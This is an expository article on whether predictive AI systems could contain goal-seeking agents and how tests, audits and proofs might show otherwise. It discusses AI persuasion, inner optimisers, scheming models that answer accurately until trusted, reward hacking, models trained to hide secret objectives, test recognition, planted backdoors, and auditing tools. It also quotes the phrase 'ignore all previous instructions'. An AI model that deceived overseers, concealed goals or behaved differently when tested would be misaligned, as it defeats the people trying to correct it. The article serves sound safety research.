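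The AI also did better at getting people to donate to a charity. In those conversations, it concentrated on concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people it had talked to about seven ways a conversation might encourage giving, such as stirring emotions or providing information. These participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven.

The job of these systems was to change people's minds, so the results don't show that a predictor asked for the probability of rain would try to influence anyone. They do show that a system limited to written text, as many oracles are, can persuade people more than experienced professionals can. The choice of criterion is therefore especially important when an oracle explains its plans. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers already train chatbots partly on people's approval, which rewards answers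 for their effect on the reader. An oracle trained that way to recommend cancer treatments could learn to make the third plan in the table sound like the best one, and a minister who had stopped checking would be unlikely to notice.

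## Can a model trained only to predict contain an agent?

This question doesn't arise for a written theory. Newton wrote his formula himself, and it is too simple to contain a goal that he overlooked. But nobody chose the steps inside a trained network. Training selects for good answers, whether the procedure that produces them is a collection of rules of thumb or a search for the best way to achieve something.

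Researchers have described three ways a predictor could come to contain an agent, and the evidence for them differs greatly. Training might produce a search process with its own objective, the model might imitate the people who wrote its training text, or the theories that an ideal predictor evaluates might themselves contain agents.

### The argument for inner optimisers

An **inner optimiser** is a search process that pursues some objective and arises inside a trained model without anyone having designed it. The idea comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls it a "mesa-optimizer". The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective stored inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser,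 because its designer did all the searching. The definition concerns what happens inside a system, so you can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system meets it.

The main analogy is evolution, which selects organisms for leaving descendants. Most organisms, such as plants, only follow rules that evolution has tuned. Humans also make plans, often for goals other than reproduction, as when a couple decides not to have children.

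Their argument has four steps:

1. Doing a hard task well takes a certain amount of searching. The training program can do it in advance, by finding good rules of thumb, or the trained model can do it each time it gets a new case.
2. The more varied the cases are, the more it helps to search when a case arrives, because no set of rules will suit them all.
3. Training tends to favour simple models, and a search can be simpler than the behaviour it produces. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes.
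4. The model's objective only has to agree with the developers' objective on the training data. If every door in training is red, a model that looks for red things will score as well as one that looks for doors, until it meets a blue door.

Hubinger and colleagues support the second step with a toy model. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the number of candidate solutions. It can use f(x) of them to build a search that contributes x bits to every case, and it divides the rest among N different kinds of case. Each case then gets

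(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training has 1,000 bits of optimization available, and building a search that contributes 20 bits to each kind of case uses 400 of them. With 10 kinds of case, rules of thumb alone provide 100 bits for each, and adding the search lowers the total to 60 + 20 = 80. With 100 kinds, rules of thumb alone provide only 10 bits for each, and adding the search raises the total to 6 + 20 = 26. A predictor that takes any question people can put into words faces far more than 100 kinds. Many of those questions are about people, who make plans, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model able to reason about planning could use the same machinery to plan.

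"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) presents all this as hypothesis. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half of a search algorithm may be useless, so training might never produce a complete one. Training that favours fast models would also work against search. The paper states that existing systems did not produce dangerous inner optimisers, and that the conditions for producing them were very poorly understood.

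Even if all four steps hold, a predictor might learn only to search for good answers, for example by going through possible explanations of the data and keeping the one that fits best. Its objective might still be slightly wrong, as with the red doors. A model trained on hospital records might look for what a doctor would write down instead of what is wrong with the patient. It would repeat doctors' mistakes, but it would not choose its answers for their effects. As explained earlier, training on past data never rewards a goal about the outside world.

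### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best evidence that networks learn to look ahead comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess program that normally combines a network with a separate search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network without the search. The network processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move. It is a kind of predictor, since its developers trained it to predict which moves an earlier version's search would favour.

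Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. They changed each position slightly, such as by removing a piece, in a way that greatly affected this network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the stronger network on the original position while replacing its internal numbers for one square with those from the altered position.

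When Jenner and colleagues chose the square where the player's second move would land, the network became much less likely to find the first move. In one of the middle layers, the average effect was equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move lands, no other square had an average effect larger than the equivalent of a fall from 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. They also trained a small classifier to read the player's second move from the network's internal numbers. It correctly identified where the piece would land 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when they used an untrained copy of the network.

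They did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which would make its computation more like a search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does. When Cruz disturbed the squares involved in one good line, the network often switched to another. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far as seven ahead, counting both players' moves.

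The network does not always play the move that its look-ahead finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network favoured after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move, usually a quieter one instead of a sacrifice. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the network's second output, which estimates the chance of winning, was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network to weaken its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

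The network can compute a winning line and rate it more highly than the move it recommends. A system that consistently selected moves in order to win would not do this. Predicting a good player's moves requires some of that player's reasoning, and a network can learn that reasoning in training without acquiring a goal that governs its output.

Language models also look ahead, though how far depends on the model. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences to continue, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", a model must have "accountant" ready one step early. The smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose the right article. Switching off its internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, so the model was using them. But when finishing rhyming couplets,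 the models seldom planned a line around its last word. By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found longer-range planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a first line ending in "grab it", an internal feature for "rabbit" controlled the rhyme and also shaped the words leading up to it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested rhyming in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, before the second line began. Only Gemma-3-27B used the information there. The other two relied on the rhyme word in the first line when they produced the rhyme. Finding information about the rhyme at the line break is therefore not enough to show that a model is using it to plan.

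This kind of planning helps a model predict text. People who are about to write "accountant" put "an" before it, so a model that plans for "accountant" improves its score on the very next word.

### Is the best predictor a consequentialist?

Safety researchers disagree about whether training for accuracy is likely to produce a **consequentialist**, a system that chooses actions by their expected consequences. Those who think it is likely point to how humans solve hard problems. A scientist who wants to predict whether a drug will work must decide which papers to read, which calculation to try first and when to give up on an approach, basing each choice on what it is likely to achieve. A network that predicts equally well may need to make similar choices. They argue that because this way of thinking works on almost any subject, training on many hard subjects should favour it over separate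 rules for each subject.

They also argue that training might not remove a dangerous consequentialist. If a model pursued some outcome in the world and could tell that it was still in training, its best strategy might be to answer accurately until people relied on it. It would then have the same loss as a harmless model.

Sceptics reply that this argument assumes a finished schemer and addresses only whether training would keep it. Gradient descent has to build the model through small changes, and an early version would sometimes mistake training for deployment and slant an answer. Suppose it does this on one question in a thousand, reporting 50 per cent when its best estimate is 90. If that estimate is right, the slanted answer adds about 0.37 to the expected logarithmic loss on that question, or 0.00037 to the average over all questions. This penalty is tiny, but each slip pushes the parameters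 away from slanting, and with past data slanting earns no reward to offset the penalty.

The sceptics add that a low training loss is compatible with many kinds of later behaviour. A model that predicted well in training but printed only error messages after release would also have a perfect score, yet nobody expects training to produce one. The other side can reply that planning, unlike printing error messages, helps a model make predictions, so training would already have built most of what a schemer needs.

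That answer supports the idea that a network could direct its own reasoning by choosing calculations that help produce its output, but it does not explain why the network would have an objective concerning what happens afterwards. The sceptics' case also has a gap, because the penalty works only while the model makes mistakes. A model might learn to recognise training before it acquired any goal about the world, perhaps from text describing how developers train AI, and a goal that appeared later would then incur no penalty. Nobody knows which would come first, or whether such a goal would appear at all. The sceptics seem to have the better argument for models trained on fixed data, but their argument is weaker for models also trained by reinforcement learning on the results of actions.

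### Imitating people who have goals

A model of human text does not need a goal to write like someone who has one. If a prompt begins like a letter from a blackmailer, the most probable continuation contains a threat. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio points out that language models learn to imitate text written by people pursuing goals, so the patterns the models reproduce carry those goals. He mentions self-preservation as a theme in much of human writing, and he distinguishes goals learned by imitation from those that come from reinforcement learning.

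A good deal of text about AI describes machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model trained on it might predict that an AI assistant will behave that way, and then do so itself when told it is an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

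They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and told it that it was an AI. In one scenario, it could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
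|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Stories about badly behaved AI made a small difference, and only in scenarios like those in the stories. Examples of well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to new scenarios and partly remained after the kind of further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. When Tice and colleagues also instructed the chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on examples of well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on stories about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one at this stage. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if the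 model has already been trained on many examples of it.

Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run for each model, so a difference as small as the one between 45 and 51 per cent may be partly due to chance. The models also only chose between two written options and did not have to carry out a deception. Tice and colleagues say the scenarios show how a model predicts that an AI assistant would behave. This matters for an oracle because a raw model that expects a fictional AI to lie may be predicting its training text correctly, but the prediction becomes misbehaviour when someone uses it to decide what a real AI does.

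*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a related preliminary result. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading, as some of the proof-finding models did. The researchers trained models on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to reward hack but contained no examples of it. Afterwards, the models reward hacked more or less often, depending on the documents.

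Later experiments suggest that motives learned from text are shallow. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a dispatcher chooses ships for trading runs. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, a large model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and one trained on the profit documents chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

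They then replaced 2 per cent of the examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46 per cent of the time. In conversation, the altered charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so asking it about its motives would not have revealed the change.

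Models that learn to hack rewards sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training on artificial documents could prevent this. The researchers trained a model with 70 billion parameters on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a service to developers, because it exposes flaws that they can fix. They hoped that a model that later learned to hack would not infer that it was a bad AI in general, but the documents did not protect against emergent misalignment.

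The two studies concern motives that the experimenters wanted to instil, and bad motives might be harder to remove than good ones. If they are not, developers could quite easily remove unwanted motives that a predictor picked up from text, but a little careless training could also undo the good ones. Both effects would make a predictor's later training matter at least as much as the stories it has read.

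### Agents inside the hypotheses

The third argument concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build. **Solomonoff induction**, named after mathematician Ray Solomonoff, treats every computer program that could print the observed data as a hypothesis. A program's prior probability halves with each extra bit of length, as in the coin example at the start. The predictor discards programs whose output doesn't match the data so far and forecasts from what the remaining programs print next. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* calls it a theoretical ideal for predicting sequences that come from a computable process.

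Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that this prior is "malign", and Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, developed the argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes from simple laws, and intelligent beings could evolve in some of those universes.
2. These beings could work out that somebody in another universe might be using Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. They could also work out that a program that simulates their own universe, and prints what it finds at some easily described place, is one of the hypotheses.
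3. By simulating the other universe, they could learn what data the predictor has seen, and write the same data in that place.
4. At a critical moment, they could write something false that would lead the predictor's users to do what they want.

Bayes' rule would not lower the probability of the beings' program relative to the honest program before the false answer, because all its predictions until then would have been correct. Their program would still have to be more probable than the honest program, which simulates the predictor's own universe and prints the true data. The honest program could be longer because it has to specify both the laws of physics and which of a vast number of data streams to print, whereas the beings can concentrate on the few streams that important decisions depend on. If their program were ten bits shorter, it would start with 1,024 times the probability. With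 only these two programs left, the predictor would give the false answer a probability of 99.9 per cent.

The predictor never has goals in this scenario. It even meets the definition of honesty in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, since its answers depend only on its prior, data and class of models. But its hypotheses contain agents, and the users would suffer an error that an agent had deliberately directed at them.

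One objection is that the malign argument depends on which of two programs is shorter when both fit all the data so far, and a program's length depends on the programming language. A program that is ten bits shorter than its rival in one language could be ten bits longer in another. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses this dependence on language as a general problem for the theory. The usual reply is that different languages lead to the same predictions once there is enough data, but this does not remove the problem while both programs still fit the data. The argument's steps about what the beings would want and could find out are also unproved conjectures.

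Solomonoff induction also can't run on any real computer, and a real system that approximated it might not have the same flaw. Simulating a universe until intelligent life evolves takes an enormous amount of computation, so a predictor that limited how long each hypothesis could run would exclude programs that do this. It would also exclude some true theories whose predictions take a long time to compute. Ordinary training resembles Solomonoff induction even less. Gradient descent adjusts one network of fixed size, which does too little calculation for each word it produces to simulate a universe.

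In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to take the argument more seriously for a different reason. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Every real predictor does, so Solomonoff induction starts with an inaccurate model of its own position, which someone might be able to exploit. Wyeth still has many reservations about whether the attack would work.

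### What each route would need to produce danger

The malign prior scenario requires the most assumptions. Developers would have to build a predictor that weighed very large numbers of programs, including some that contain whole civilisations, and then trust it with a decision important enough for beings in those civilisations to attack it. A very capable network might conceivably reason about such beings without simulating them, but it would also have to conclude that they probably control its data.

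To be dangerous, an inner optimiser would need to plan, to have an objective that extends beyond its answer to what people do with it, and to answer accurately for as long as developers were correcting it. The chess and rhyming studies found internal planning in networks trained largely or entirely to predict, but they give no evidence of the other two. The methods used in these studies could reveal an objective of this kind in a predictor, and the next section discusses how reliable those methods are.

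A predictive model can imitate an agent without a hidden objective or unusual capability. Someone only has to ask it for the words an agent would write and connect them to a system that acts on them, as companies already do when they turn language models into agents. A milder form of the problem can affect a user who only wants information. If asked whether a drug is safe, a model of human text may answer as the drug's manufacturer would, because manufacturers write a lot of the text about drugs. LawZero's proposed remedy, discussed later, is to train the predictor to separate what people have said from what is true.

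## How far can tests and inspection show that a model does only its stated job?

People who use Newton's theory of gravitation do not have to take anyone's word for what it does. It gives the force between two bodies as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Anyone can read the formula, and it is too short to hide a second purpose. The shape of an orbit follows from it by mathematics: a planet that feels only the Sun's pull moves in an ellipse, which Kepler had already found from observations. Later astronomers tested the theory on things Newton never saw. In 1846 they found Neptune within about one degree of the place that Urbain Le Verrier had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

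The theory also has a known failure. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, and the pull of the other planets explains all but 43 arcseconds of the turning per century, an error that takes more than 8,000 years to reach one degree. Astronomers looked for another unseen planet and never found one. Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915, and it gives the size of Newton's error everywhere else. The error grows with the strength of gravity and the speed of the bodies, so an engineer can work out in advance whether Newton's formula is accurate enough for a particular job.

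A trained model offers few of these grounds for trust. Outsiders can test it if its developers let them, but they cannot understand it by reading its parameters, as they can understand a formula by reading it. Nobody derived its answers from principles that others accept, and usually nobody knows where it will start to fail.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planets' positions well enough must have learned the law of gravity. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, then trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. For solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

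The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it a little further to predict the force on a planet. This should be easy for a system that already uses Newton's law, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance. For the planets of our solar system, they gave the network the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly.

To see what rule the network was following, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on thousands more systems and ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of the network's answers and got five different formulas. One of them was

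F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't mention distance at all. Neither do two of the others. As a check, they gave a very simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, and ran the same formula search on its answers. The search returned Newton's law all five times, so the search itself was not at fault.

The same paper gives a clue about what such networks learn instead. A network trained on the board game Othello nearly always made legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned it to report the position on the board, it often got the position wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had learned little about the board beyond what it needed to make legal moves.

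*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) replied that the design of the orbit network was partly to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors during training, which taught the network to recover from its own mistakes. When the network could use the last 100 positions, it learned to calculate the dimensions of the ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done, but when it could use only the last two, it learned to calculate the force.

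The ellipse version made better predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the one that makes less use of Newton's law. The difference would matter if a second star passed through the system. Newton's formula covers that case with one more term, whereas fitting ellipses gives no basis for predicting a departure from the old curve. Liu and colleagues used simplified orbits, and they could find the force inside the network only because they already knew what to look for.

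Fitting ellipses is a harmless way to predict planets, and nothing here suggests that the orbit networks had goals. But they show that we can be unsure what a model is computing even when its performance is nearly perfect, so we could also miss a hidden goal.

### What a clean record proves

Testing can still put a limit on how often a model fails. If it fails on each question with probability p, the chance that it gets n independent questions right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would make the clean record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

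p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A model that answers 10,000 questions without a failure therefore has a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence.

That may not be low enough, because a model that answers ten million questions a day could still give up to 3,000 bad answers. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need three million clean answers and a way to tell that each one was clean.

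The rule also assumes that the questions are independent. If the testers wrote 100 questions and reworded each 100 times, they would have 10,000 answers but perhaps little more information than 100 answers provide. The limit would then be closer to 3 per cent.

The most important condition is that the test questions must come from the same distribution as the questions people will ask. Suppose one question in 100,000 comes from a head of government deciding whether to go to war, and the model gives a disastrous answer to every one of them. A random test of 10,000 questions has about a 90 per cent chance of including none of these. Such a test would correctly put the overall failure rate below 3 in 10,000, but it would not measure how the model answers the questions that matter most. Testers can add more questions of this kind, but only if they think of them. The distribution also changes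 when someone connects the model to a program that searches for plans the model rates as safe, as in the earlier example of the 10,000 dangerous plans.

Language models can also sometimes recognise a test, and may then respond differently than they would to a real user. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer can plant behaviour that no practical amount of testing will reveal. Testing alone therefore cannot provide a general guarantee that a model has no hidden behaviour, though the result concerns deliberate sabotage and does not mean that ordinary training produces anything so well hidden.

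### Asking the model what it knows

If a model's answers don't reveal how it works, its developers might try training it to report the information it holds. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes why this is difficult. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens, the AI would correctly predict that the camera would show a diamond. Its internal state may also reflect the theft, since tracking what is really in the vault helps it predict later footage.

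The owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there. So the developers add a "reporter", a component that reads the AI's internal numbers and answers questions in words. They train it on cases where people know the right answer. But two quite different reporters would do equally well:

- One translates what the AI represents as true. After the theft, it answers that the diamond is gone.
- The other works out what a person who had seen the footage would say. After the theft, it answers that the diamond is safe.

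The two reporters give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, and the training data contains only those cases. They therefore have the same loss on every example, so training does not directly favour the translator. Developers could stage some thefts and add them to the data, but this only helps with tricks that people can recognise. A reporter that predicts the opinion of a better-informed person would also get the staged thefts right, but it would still fail on a trick that nobody has understood.

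This problem can arise even if the AI doesn't want anything. A reporter that imitates human judgement is only doing what its training rewarded, and it will be accurate most of the time. It is least useful when the machine has information that people lack, which is when they would most like to have an oracle. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of possible solutions and described a way each could fail. They were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so one that fails their test might still work on many real models.

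### Looking inside

Inspectors try to avoid this problem by reading a model's internal numbers directly. The best-known trial of this approach is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a secret objective and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired its objective. It was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that the automatic graders used in training chatbots share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes with chocolate in them and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. Its underlying objective was to please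 the grader. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this objective.

That result is impressive, but in earlier work on this model, success depended on access to the training data. Searching that data for "reward model", the technical name for such a grader, leads almost directly to the invented study. If a goal arose by accident, the training data would probably contain no document describing it.

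Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to find the objective without the data. They trained two copies of a language model together. The first copy receives the numbers at a single point inside the model under study and describes them in words, and the second reconstructs the numbers from that description. Both are trained to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. Nobody grades the descriptions on whether they sound right, which removes one pressure that could lead the first copy to produce what people expect to hear.

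AI agents equipped with this tool sometimes identified the secret objective without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read a description of the model's internal numbers that mentioned "known reward model biases". Descriptions taken near the middle of the network revealed the objective, but those taken two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular preferences and not the grader. An auditor who had looked only there would have missed the reason for those preferences.

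The method has also been useful on a model without a planted secret. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, on flimsy evidence, that the user was a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

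The researchers used the same tool to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. On 10 of 16 standard evaluations, more than 5 per cent of its responses showed such signs, and in seven of those ten its written answers never mentioned a test. For comparison, the tool flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. When the researchers made the test questions more realistic, the signs became less common or stayed the same. These results are good evidence that the tool detects something real, though the researchers warn that the percentages do not measure how strongly the model believes anything.

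Individual descriptions are much less reliable. They often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. Auditors can check those statements against the text, but they can't check statements about the model's reasoning, so there is little reason to trust every detail of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other means. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a scoring model could pick out the true description of a set of internal numbers. The scoring model picked the true description over descriptions of other sets in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description, fluently rewritten with one to four false claims, it picked the true one only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The paper's explanation is that a description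 must distinguish one set of numbers from another to allow good reconstruction, but it can do so even if some of its claims are false.

More training doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured how well the method reveals knowledge that a model has not expressed, along with other auditing skills. All the scores rose early in training, but some fell again with longer training. They also developed changes to the method that reduce false claims.

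### How often do audits succeed?

A single game with four teams can't show how often an audit would succeed on other models. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

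With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator named the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool used a second AI to write many varied texts for the model to continue, and raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the model. Tools that read the model's internal numbers helped on the easiest models but slightly lowered success on those most strongly trained against confessing. Average success across all tools ranged from 51 per cent for the easiest type of model to 22 per cent for the hardest.

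Often a tool found the evidence and the investigator did not understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test answers. A tool picked out internal features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might have done better with the same tools.

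Auditors also do best with models that readily state their own biases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match, between how readily models stated a planted bias and how often an auditor found it by asking questions. A high success rate on such models is therefore weak evidence that an audit would work on a model that doesn't state its bias.

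Internal evidence can be very clear when auditors know what triggers a hidden objective. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on two models, each with three planted objectives. One objective was to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and another was to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles used to predict planetary positions before Kepler. The researchers compared each model's internal features on prompts that did and did not trigger the objective. The features that differed most pointed directly to the objective, and suppressing them removed the behaviour completely without affecting responses to ordinary prompts. But the researchers already had prompts that triggered each objective, and an auditor of an unknown model does not.

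Bayes' rule shows how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit would find such a goal 58 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal falls to

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 0.045

or 4.5 per cent. If the audit would find only 22 per cent of such goals, the probability falls just to 8 per cent. These detection rates come from behaviours that researchers planted on purpose, through a short period of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. Nobody has a collection of models with naturally occurring hidden goals to practise on, so the true detection rate is unknown.

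### Proving what a network will do

A test samples a model's answers, but a proof can cover all of them. Here is a tiny network with one input, x, between 0 and 1:

a = max(0, 2x − 1)
b = max(0, 1 − x)
y = a + b

The two units a and b each output zero or a positive number, as units in many real networks do. We can prove that the output y is never more than 1 by considering two cases. If x is less than one-half, a is zero and y = 1 − x, which is at most 1. If x is one-half or more, y = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x, which is also at most 1. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, and it would hold even if the network had learned to recognise tests.

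Verification is difficult because a network with 300 units that can each be on or off has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. Verification programs therefore have to rule out huge groups of combinations at once. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues did this for a set of networks of that size, designed to help drones avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that a network would advise a sharp right turn whenever another aircraft was close and approaching from the left, for every combination of distance, angle and speed in a stated range.

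Later programs can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove something much narrower. A typical proof shows that no change below a certain size to the pixels of one photograph will alter the network's label for it, and each photograph needs a separate proof. Leading language models are far larger than these classifiers.

Even with unlimited computing power, a proof would help only if someone could write down the right condition to prove. "Close and approaching from the left" is easy to express as a range of numbers, but nobody knows how to express "does not try to influence its readers" as a condition on a language model's inputs and outputs. It is simple to prove that a predictor always returns a number between 0 and 1, but that proof does not show whether the number is the predictor's best estimate.

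### Which grounds are strongest?

A proof about a model is the strongest evidence that it does only its stated job, because the proof covers every case in its range. Such proofs are available only for small networks and simple properties. In formal mathematics, users can instead check the proof of each answer.

A readable mechanism that has passed independent tests comes next. Newton's law is an example, and it is trustworthy even though it gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. Researchers have found readable mechanisms in parts of networks, such as the look-ahead in the chess program, but they have not explained a whole large model this way.

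Random testing and inspection both give limited evidence that a model does only its stated job, and which is better depends on the worry. For ordinary mistakes, testing is better because it measures how often they occur, as long as the test questions resemble the real ones. For a goal that a model conceals, inspection is better because it does not depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Bengio and colleagues warn that goals nobody designed may not be detectable from a system's stated outputs, which is one reason they rely on an argument about training instead. At present, though, inspection is much better at finding a problem than at showing that there isn't one.

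A model's description of itself is the weakest evidence that it does only its stated job. For example, the dispatcher model described earlier kept endorsing its charter after it had mostly stopped following it.

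## Can the training method guarantee a predictor without goals?

Tests and inspection require a finished model, but LawZero wants to show in advance that a particular training method is very unlikely to produce a predictor that works towards harm. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues combine special labels for the training data, a single correct target for training, a restriction on what training may reward, and a guardrail that withholds dangerous answers.

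### Separating claims from facts

LawZero proposes **contextualisation**, which attaches a source to every claim in the training data, to stop a predictor from repeating whatever its sources say. The claim "this drug is safe" on a company's web page becomes a record that the company wrote this on a certain date. The record is true even if the drug is poisonous. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements enter the data as plain facts.

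The predictor still has to estimate whether the drug is safe, although the data never include the answer. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for a record, and the predictor assigns each one a probability. Whenever a record contains a claim X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the statements. People can then ask whether X is true rather than what someone would say about it.

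Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drug starts with an even chance of being safe. Its manufacturer would call it safe with probability 0.95 if it were safe and 0.90 if it weren't, so the manufacturer's claim raises the probability of safety only to 51 per cent. An independent laboratory would report a problem with probability 0.1 if the drug were safe and 0.8 if it weren't. If the laboratory reports one, the probability of safety falls to 12 per cent. A thousand copies of the manufacturer's press release would hardly change this probability, because they all have the same cause. But they could strongly influence a model that learned to continue text about the drug.

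These labels should also weaken some attacks. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system would treat the words "ignore all previous instructions" only as evidence that somebody wrote them.

The 2026 paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. A person or program has to decide what counts as a measurement. If a forged measurement gets the wrong label, it enters the data as a fact. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could attack the labelling program.

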